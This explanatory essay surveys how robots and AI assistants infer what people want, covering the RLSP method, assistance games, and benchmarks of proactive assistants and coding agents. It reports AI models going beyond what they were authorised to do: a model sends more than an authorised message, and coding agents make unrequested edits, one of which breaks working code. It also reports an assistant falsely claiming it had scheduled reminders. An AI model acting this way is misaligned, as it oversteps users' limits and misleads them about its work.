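They compared the two methods in the worlds with the vase, the train and the batteries, varying the width of the curve in each. The methods performed very similarly, though there was slight evidence that the sum is less sensitive to a badly chosen setting. The sum also works when the two rewards use different features.

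### Separating Alice's errands from her conditions

Adding the rewards can also make the robot do the wrong job. Suppose Alice asks it to water three apple trees, for one point each, and it has inferred from her basket that every apple picked is worth 0.8 points. Ten apples are still on the trees, and there is time for only one job. Picking is worth 8 points and watering is worth 3*λ*, so the robot picks apples unless *λ* is above about 2.7. Raising *λ* that far would get the trees watered, but it would also give the robot less reason to protect everything else in the orchard.

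The split between task and conditions that Shah and colleagues suggest would avoid this. They call the part of the inferred reward that covers the conditions $\theta_{\text{frame}}$, after the frame problem, and the robot maximizes

$$\theta_{\text{frame}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

so that it waters the trees and leaves Alice's vase alone, and her apple picking no longer affects it.

To see how comparing several people could reveal the split, imagine that three people take turns living in a house, and that the robot infers a reward from the state each of them leaves behind. These weights are invented:

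| Person | At the black door | Apples in the basket | Clean cups on the rack | Broken vases | Shelves on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

In a model with one frame shared by everyone and a separate task for each person, the vases would belong to the frame, and the door, apples and cups would belong to the tasks. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that one person whose task changes over time could provide the same contrast.

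In the last column, all three inferred rewards lean slightly against shelves because nobody has put one up, so the model will treat the bare wall as a condition that the whole household wants to keep. The split removes other people's errands but keeps the status quo bias against changes that nobody has begun. It could also drop a condition that only one person cares about. If only Alice minds when somebody moves the pieces of her unfinished chess game, the model may treat this preference as part of her task.

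Kim and colleagues test a similar idea in their work on shared safety constraints, but with demonstrations and tasks the robot already knows. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, also start from a known task, but learn the person's preferences by asking questions. Their simulated robot must set a table, but people may differ on whether it should leave the cupboards open or closed, how many of them it should operate, and in what order it should do the parts of the job. In each question, the person sees two ways of doing the job and picks one.

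Both ways complete the task, so no preference can outweigh the instruction, and the robot does not need a *λ*. But if the only way to the table led through the vase, the robot would break the vase unless someone had made keeping it intact part of the task.

A single answer may also have several explanations. If one version closes the cupboards and serves the snacks before setting out the dishes, and the other does neither, a person who picks the first may care about either or both. Narcomey and colleagues therefore train a network to give probabilities for each preference. They describe the method as promising even when the answers contain errors, but they tested it with simulated people.

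### The room as a starting belief

In his dissertation, Shah uses a model that has no separate rewards to add. The robot tries to maximize one reward function, which only the person knows, and everything it sees or hears is evidence about that function. The state of the world supplies a prior belief, which later evidence updates:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{state},\text{instruction})\propto P(\theta)\,P(\text{state}\mid\theta)\,P(\text{instruction}\mid\theta,\text{state})$$

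The last factor depends on the state because people ask for what is missing. Suppose that, after seeing the mess, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.1 to Alice wanting the room tidy. If she does want it tidy, she will ask the robot to tidy with probability 0.5, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.001. When she asks, the robot's probability that she wants the room tidy rises to 0.98. Its probability of 0.85 that she cares about the vase does not change, because she would be equally likely to ask for tidying either way. The robot thus relies on the instruction for the mess and on the state for the vase, which no single *λ* could guarantee.

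This works only if the robot has first interpreted the room sensibly. Under RLSP's assumptions, ten messy steps are about 22,000 times more likely if Alice likes mess by one point than if she likes tidiness by one point. Her request is 500 times more likely if she likes tidiness. A robot that began with even odds would still conclude, at 44 to 1, that she prefers the mess, and would treat her request as a slip of the tongue. To give her request its proper weight, the robot must allow for the possibility that she was too busy to tidy.

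The robot can also misinterpret what an instruction leaves out. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, treats a specified reward as evidence that the robot should interpret in light of the situation its designer had in mind. He and his colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. It assumes that a designer tends to pick a specified reward that would lead to good behaviour in that situation, *M*:

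$$P(\theta_{\text{spec}}\mid\theta,M)\propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here *V* is how well a robot following the specified reward would do in *M*, as judged by the true reward *θ*, and *β* is how carefully the designer chooses. If Alice was picturing a room without a vase, *V* is the same whatever she thinks of vases, so her silence about them is no evidence that she is indifferent. The robot can then rely on what the state shows.

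A commenter asked Shah whether inverse reward design and RLSP could be combined. He agreed that they seemed to fit together, and suggested using inverse reward design to get a range of plausible reward functions, then giving that range to RLSP as its prior. He saw a difficulty in testing this, because inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real one, and the environments researchers had built for it didn't include a person who had already been acting on their own preferences, which RLSP needs.

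A more general framework, reward-rational choice, extends the same reasoning to almost anything a person does around a robot. Alice may push the robot's arm aside, switch it off in a panic or line up her shoes by the door. Each time she chooses one of the options available to her, so the robot can apply the formula that Freedman and colleagues used for observed states. If she switches it off, it should infer that what it was about to do was very bad, and avoid doing it next time. The type of response she chooses is also evidence, since she probably would not switch the robot off for folding a towel badly.

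### Recording people instead

If more evidence is better, relying on a single state may seem odd, since IRL can use records of what people do, and such records are plentiful. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that researchers used to discuss for making AI systems safe. They would infer a reward function for human values from a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximize it. People knew at the time that the plan had many problems.

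A commenter raised a version of this with Shah, in which many people would wear recording devices for months or years. Shah replied that a year of recordings should do better than RLSP with a planning horizon of a year, because the recordings would provide far more data. The commenter then proposed comparing the methods given equal resources, since having RLSP assume a longer past might take few extra resources, whereas each further year of recording would take as many as the last and probably teach less. Shah still suspected that recordings would do significantly better. He pointed out that slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions can lead to large errors in the reward RLSP infers.

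He thought the state might have one advantage, because a reward function that mostly favours keeping things as they are may be less dangerous to maximize, even though it captures less of what people care about. But he expected both methods to work badly if a system simply maximized the resulting reward function. These were guesses, and neither side of the exchange offered an experiment.

Extending the horizon also doesn't give RLSP any more data. It still has one state, and only assumes that more years of activity came before it. The room contains no record of what Alice tried and gave up. A recording of her behaviour could reveal a wish that left no mark on the room. It might show her measuring the wall, or looking at shelves in a shop and leaving without one. If she never did anything about a shelf, we would learn no more from the recording than from the wall about whether she wanted one.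 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of her behaviour would be open to opposite interpretations without further assumptions.

### Planning to ask

Systems that learn what people want usually have one part that works out a reward function and another that acts on it. Shah discussed an alternative, the *assistance game*, on TalkRL in connection with *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper he led. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world for the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Learning about the reward helps the robot achieve it, so the robot can plan how to learn alongside its other actions.

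In Shah's example, a robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and can't reach her. But all three pies have the same crust, so it can make the crust now, ask her about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A system that must settle on a reward function before it acts can't form this plan. Similarly, a robot that suspects Alice wants a shelf could measure the wall while she is out and wait to drill until it has spoken to her.

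A robot that plans can also work out which questions are worth asking. Shah imagined a household robot whose only aim was to learn Alice's reward function. It might sensibly start by asking when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would hide if aliens came from Mars, since every answer would reveal something about her preferences. A robot that also considers what it is likely to do can postpone the question about aliens until there is some sign of them.

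The robot may not need to ask if it can watch. In another of Shah's examples, it starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is almost certainly welcome. It then sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. It learns the goal in time to help with that same pie, rather than only with the next one.

Shah told TalkRL that the paper describes robots that are optimal according to its mathematics, but not how to build them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem. It studies a person and an assistant who play an assistance game repeatedly, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees on the assistant's *regret*, the gap between the reward the pair earned and what they would have earned with the best joint policy.

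In their setting, the assistant sees what both players did and how much reward they got. The person can work out what a different pair of actions would have earned, but the assistant can't, because it doesn't know the person's preference. Similarly, after an evening with the lamp by the sofa, an assistant in Alice's room could learn how well that arrangement worked, but not directly how well a shelf would have worked.

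### Whether to ask about the shelf

After seeing the bare wall, the robot put the probability that Alice wants a shelf at 0.20, assuming a 60 per cent chance that something would have stopped her from putting one up. In this example, building a shelf scores 10 points if she wants one and −5 if she doesn't, and asking her loses 1 point for the interruption. If asked, she answers truthfully, and the robot then builds only if she says yes.

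| What the robot does | Result if she wants a shelf | Result if she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds without asking | 10 | −5 | −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 9 | −1 | 1 |

The robot should ask, although it thinks she will probably say no. The observed state gave too little evidence to justify building, but enough to justify a question. If *p* is the robot's belief that she wants a shelf, asking is worth 10*p* − 1 and building without asking is worth 15*p* − 5. So asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.8. Below 0.1 a question isn't worth the interruption, and above 0.8 building without asking is better.

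A visitor who had lived with piles of books reached a belief of 0.71 earlier. That visitor should still ask, because asking is worth 6.1 points, slightly more than the 5.65 for building. A robot that assumed Alice nearly always does what she wants with her walls had a belief of 0.02. For that robot, asking is worth −0.8 points, so it doesn't ask. A poor model of what holds people back can therefore skew a robot's belief and also keep it from getting the answer that would correct it.

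These results also depend on how many points an unwanted hook or a question would take away. If the hook peeled off without a mark, Alice might lose only half a point if she didn't want it. With the same belief and benefit, putting it up unasked would then be worth 1.6 points, more than asking. And if the robot waited until she was free, so that asking took away only 0.2 points, the question would break even at a belief of just 0.02.

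Shah and colleagues suggest finding good questions with the sampling version of their algorithm, which estimates how certain each inferred weight is. The robot could ask about features whose weights are uncertain, such as the vase in the far corner. It could also ask when the state gives clear evidence against the instruction. If Alice tells it to clear the floor, and someone has plainly kept one stack of books there on purpose for years, she may have forgotten to mention the stack.

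### When Alice cannot judge the offer

The table assumes that Alice knows whether she would like a shelf. If she has never lived with one, she may guess wrong. Let *q* be the probability that her answer is correct, whichever answer that is. With *p* at 0.20, asking is then worth

$$10\,p\,q-5\,(1-p)(1-q)-1=6q-5$$

If her answers are right 90 per cent of the time, the question is still worth 0.4 of a point. At 80 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the robot should not ask. At about 83 per cent it is worth nothing. Her wrong answers do so much harm because she probably doesn't want a shelf, which makes a mistaken yes more likely than a mistaken no.

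One remedy is to let her try a temporary shelf. If putting it up and taking it down subtracts 1.5 points, and she knows for certain after a week whether she wants it, the trial is worth 0.5 of a point, which is better than asking her to guess. But she may then keep the shelf partly because it is already there.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) proposes that the assistant advise the person instead of deciding for them. While advising, the assistant learns about the person's biases and reward, but only where they matter to the decision. For example, if Alice is refusing because she thinks the wall could not hold her books, the robot can tell her how much weight the wall can hold and let her decide.

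*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options whose rewards a person can discover only by trying them, like slot machines with different odds. In the paper's version, a robot sees which options the person tries but not how rewarding they were. If it treats early attempts as settled preferences, its help can be worse than none. For example, suppose Alice moves her sofa each week to see where she likes it best. If a robot assumes the first week's position is her favourite and keeps moving the sofa back, she can't find out which position she prefers.

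Chan and colleagues also found that people who do better alone do not always do better with the robot's help. How well they do with help depends on how much the robot can learn from their choices about the rewards they have experienced. Someone who stays with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one may do worse alone, but is easier for a robot to understand.

### When there are too many changes to ask about

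A robot that only has to avoid damage can limit its questions to the things its actions would alter. Before crossing to the purple door, for example, it might need to ask only about the vase and a rug. A robot looking for improvements can't limit its questions this way, because Alice might like any of the changes she hasn't made.

Suppose there are 1,000 such changes, and each has a 0.02 chance of being welcome and worth 10 points. About 20 of them would please her, for 200 points in all, but asking about each one separately would subtract 1,000. Broader questions do better. Asking whether she would like anything done about her books might cover ten possible changes and still subtract only 1 point. The expected gain is 2 points, so the question is worth asking. The robot can also ask an even broader question, such as what she would like to change about the room. That subtracts very little,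 but it finds only the wishes she already has in mind, so she would not mention the pipe dripping behind the kitchen wall.

Watching a person work can help an assistant narrow down a very large number of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game in Minecraft with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, where earlier studies had used around ten or fewer. The assistant has no description of the structure it is helping a person build, so it uses the person's own building as evidence of what the finished structure should look like. This evidence is available only once the person has begun, so it doesn't help with the shelf, because Alice has put nothing on the wall for the assistant to interpret.

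Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that, instead of inferring a person's goal, a robot should increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to control what happens around them. In a world without chance, this depends on how many different states the person could reach within some number of steps. If boxes in a doorway limit Alice to 8 such states and clearing them gives her 16, the robot should clear them, whatever she plans to do next. Attainable utility preservation would penalize the same change. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach from a single step to many, which matters for long jobs such as putting up a shelf.

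A robot that followed this approach might leave a drill and some brackets where Alice could reach them. She could then put up a shelf, a picture, or nothing, and the robot would not have imposed its guess on her. But the drill would not help her if she had never thought of having a shelf or had no time to put one up.

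## Tests of assistants that offer help without being asked

Alice's computer may hold more evidence of what she wants than her room does, because people write so much down. She may have emailed a friend about shelves, or put a trip to a furniture shop in her calendar. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models that look through files, messages, calendars and screens and then offer help that nobody has requested. A correct offer can come from several kinds of evidence:

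| Source of a correct offer | What it might look like for a shelf |
|---|---|
| Traces of unfinished work | Brackets in an online shopping basket |
| Stated goals | An email in which Alice says she wants a shelf |
| Records of behaviour | She put up a shelf in each of her last three flats |
| General knowledge | People with piles of books often like shelves |

### Watching a person's screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that takes screenshots as a person uses their computer. Language models (Qwen 2.5 VL and Llama 3.3, from 2024 and early 2025) turn the screenshots into statements about the person, each with a confidence score. In one case, Gumbo saw a wedding invitation on the first author's screen and found a place to rent a suit within the author's budget. It used the invitation and general knowledge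 about weddings to infer that the author needed a suit, which was not stated anywhere on the screen.

Five people used Gumbo for five days, though on the first day it only watched. They rated 25 per cent of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. They also labelled 21 per cent as on the right track but badly carried out. For example, Gumbo told one person that it had scheduled reminders, which it couldn't do. Other poor suggestions came when the person was already doing the job or had finished it. The study doesn't report how often Gumbo missed a chance to help. The participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so their ratings may be generous.

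Some of the best suggestions met needs that the participants hadn't signalled. When one participant was reading about a new research framework, Gumbo drafted an outline of a paper connecting it to their own work. Gumbo had learned that the participant usually wrote such an outline after finding a new idea. This goes further than RLSP could, because nobody had begun the outline. However, Gumbo relied on a record of what the person did, and a robot that sees Alice's room once has no such record.

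Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested an assistant called Coco that also learns from people's reactions. Ten people used it for a week, with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, watching their screens. A thumbs-up counted as a welcome offer. A thumbs-down, or dismissing an offer without opening it, counted as an unwanted one. If a person asked for help while Coco was silent, that counted as a missed chance. The researchers combined the counts into an F1 score:

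$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is *precision*, the share of offers that were welcome, and *R* is *recall*, the share of wanted help that Coco offered. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten people got no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six got at least one later. Since everyone used the version that learns, part of the rise may have come from people getting used to Coco.

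To keep participants' screens private, the researchers examined what Coco had learned from a week with a member of their own team. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help would be welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the person was filling in a "TODO", but not when they were only scrolling past. A "TODO" marks unfinished work, so Coco would have had less reason to offer help with a document that didn't contain one.

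### Problems hidden in a workspace

Researchers can more directly measure how often an assistant fails to offer needed help if they plant the problems it should find. In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 fictional workspaces, each with about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid one problem in each, such as a missed deadline. The model also received a profile of the worker, including their colleagues, habits and usual difficulties. It had to identify the problem, choose the one action out of about 25 that would solve it, and fill in details such as whom to email.

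The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from August 2025), scored 0.40 out of 1 for the action. Answers that lacked some details got half marks. Another language model did the marking, and agreed with human markers on 81 per cent of a sample. When models failed to identify a problem, they most often had the wrong root cause. Three people scored 0.67 on a much shorter version without the irrelevant documents, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the amount of reading.

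*TIDE* (2026) extends these workspaces to contain four to six problems each. A model that lists all the problems in one go tends to find only the obvious ones. The paper's method has the model search in rounds, shows it what it has already found, and gives it patterns from previously solved cases. With this method, GPT-5 mini's average score for identifying the problems rose from 48 to 68 out of 100, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 43 to 70.

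Neither test measures unwanted help. Every workspace contains a problem, so a model is never wrong to intervene. The scoring in *TIDE* also ignores proposals that match none of the hidden problems, so a model could make dozens of useless suggestions without losing marks.

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, tested restraint as well. They simulated the email, calendar, chat, wallet and files of 50 fictional people, and let events unfold in 400 scenarios. At each point they tested, a model could look things up and then send a reminder, prepare something, act, or do nothing. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with one verdict per response. They accepted help that was useful, timely and within the assistant's authority, and they accepted doing nothing when that was the right choice. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of each model's responses:

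| Model | Acceptable | Too early | Went too far | Wrongly did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 0.1 |

The top two models date from September 2026. Across all ten models, 61 per cent of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have, but only because it almost always acted.

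In one scenario, the person had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 read this restriction but sent a message that added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. The judge decided that the model had gone too far.

A quarter of the scenarios involved what Pei and colleagues call an opportunity, an optional benefit that does no harm if the person misses it. These scenarios are the closest any of the tests comes to Alice's shelf. The models did about as well here as elsewhere, with 56 per cent of responses acceptable (45 per cent offered help and 11 per cent did nothing). However, a language model wrote the scenarios, and reviewers checked that the simulated records contained evidence for each need. The results show that assistants can find optional improvements when somebody has put clues to them in the workspace.

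### Missing less means interrupting more

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500 hours of real screen recordings, mostly from students. A model had to decide from the previous five minutes of activity whether the person needed help. The correct answer was yes if the person then turned to an AI tool. Among models without extra training or long-term records, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) was the most accurate, at 64 per cent. It caught 81 per cent of the moments when people sought help, but 39 per cent of its offers were unwanted.

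The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that turning to an AI tool is only a proxy for needing help. If a student would have welcomed a suggestion but didn't think to ask for one, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake. It therefore treats a missing request much as RLSP treats a missing shelf. Coco's count of missed chances similarly includes only help that somebody requested.

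*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, gives an example of each kind of error. One assistant failed to offer an elderly user the weather forecast that she checked every morning. Another assumed, with no evidence, that its user wanted to go shopping and opened a shopping app without asking.

The next table shows how often models offered help when it was wanted and when it wasn't. The second figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 was calculated from its published scores, which imply that about half the test moments called for help. The Coco figures come from a simulated test in which a language model played four fictional users. The last two rows come from *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a screen.

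| Test and model | Offered help when wanted | Offered help when not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 52% |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B before learning | 17% | 5% |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B after learning | 49% | 25% |
| *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability*, MAI-UI-8B using similar past cases | 100% | 100% |
| *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability*, MAI-UI-8B using the ExpActivator method | 82% | 37% |

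The fourth row describes an assistant that always offers help. Its F1 score is 81.1 out of 100, and ExpActivator's is only slightly higher, at 82.5, even though ExpActivator makes far fewer unwanted offers. The scores are close because constant offers were right in the 68 per cent of the test's situations that called for a suggestion.

Help is probably welcome much less often in ordinary life. Suppose Alice would welcome it at 100 moments out of 1,000. With the rates in the table, Coco's model would make about 17 welcome and 42 unwanted offers before learning, and about 49 welcome and 224 unwanted offers afterwards. Learning would add almost six unwanted offers for each additional welcome one. If she would welcome help at 500 of the 1,000 moments, learning would add about 160 welcome offers and about 100 unwanted ones. The same assistant could therefore be a great help in a busy week, when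 Alice often welcomes help, but a nuisance in a quiet one.

### Whether the state alone is enough

*FingerTip 20K* comes closest to testing what a model can learn from the state by itself. In *FingerTip 20K* (2025), a model has to guess what a phone user wants to do. The researchers varied whether it saw the first three screenshots, a record of what the user had wanted in the past, or both:

| What the model saw | Correct guesses |
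|---|---|
| Three screenshots | 4.3% |
| 20 past intentions | 7.2% |
| Three screenshots and 20 past intentions | 9.9% |
| Three screenshots and a summary of the most relevant past intentions | 13.8% |

The record of past intentions was more useful than the screenshots, and the two together worked best. But even the screenshots alone differ from Alice's bare wall, because they came from the start of a task the user was already doing and could contain traces of it.

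Records also helped in other studies. When Tang and colleagues organised a person's earlier activity into a network of linked facts, models' accuracy at guessing what kind of help the person wanted rose from 31 to 40 per cent. In the simulated test by Shao and colleagues, removing Coco's notes on earlier activity lowered its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.39. A model that had not learned from reactions, but could read a description of the user's preferences, also scored 0.39. This is surprising, because the simulated user's reactions came from that same description. The result suggests that an assistant may learn more about when to help from seeing how people react than from reading what they say they prefer.

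*TIDE* includes a test with no user profile, in which models look for bugs in real software. They see only the program's functions, some of which contain faults that users had reported. The four models' average scores for identifying the bugs ranged from 5 to 13 out of 100 in a single pass, and from 10 to 22 with the paper's method. With this method, the same models scored between 36 and 70 in the office workspaces, but the gap doesn't measure how much the profile helped, because bugs may be harder to find.

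Still, this is evidence that a model can find a welcome change that nobody has started. A bug is a little like a mug on the kitchen floor, because general knowledge of how programs should work can show that something is wrong. Whether to add a feature to a working program is closer to the question of the shelf, and the code alone may not answer it.

None of these studies removes records, stated goals and unfinished work all at once and then asks the workspace's owner which proposals they would welcome. So there is very little evidence about what an assistant could usefully propose from a tidy folder that its owner had never thought of changing.

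### Edits that nobody requested

Coding agents, which are language models that edit software, can act on a wrong guess without proposing it first. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges them by rules that don't treat a question as permission to change anything. If a developer asks why a function is slow, the agent should only explain, because the developer may disagree with the diagnosis or decide that the fix isn't worth making.

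Agents often seem to depend on being told the limits of a task. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which removing the sentence that stated those limits raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents keep modifying sound code if someone keeps prompting them, even after recognising that the work is complete. Claude Opus 4.8 added 42 structural elements per program on average and deleted 7. GPT-5.4 removed up to 13 elements per program that it had added a few turns earlier. Because the agents were responding to repeated prompts, this is better evidence that they comply too readily than that they make changes on their own initiative.

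An unrequested edit can also spoil a correct one. In an example from *Adversarial Review* (2026), a user asked for one new option in a program that writes tables. A single agent added it correctly in 24 lines. A system with extra agents acting as reviewer and critic wrote 32 lines, because the reviewer asked what would happen if someone used a related function separately. The main agent added code for that case and removed a working setting, and the result failed its tests. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

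A user can dismiss an unwanted suggestion in a moment, but an unwanted edit takes longer to deal with because somebody has to notice it, review it and, if it stays, maintain it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that larger changes take longer to review and that the size of a change predicts defects. Failing to offer help can also be serious, for instance if an assistant doesn't mention a deadline. None of these studies compares the time people lose to unwanted help with the time that missed help would have saved them.

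An assistant can often reduce both kinds of error by taking a smaller step. Pei and colleagues examined responses that were well timed but that the judges still rejected. Of the rejected actions taken on the person's behalf, 76 per cent went too far. Among the rejected reminders, the most common fault was too little help (53 per cent). In three quarters of the cases where an action went too far, the judges had accepted a reminder or some preparation from another model at the same moment. An assistant that suspects Alice wants a shelf could likewise show her a few designs before ordering one.
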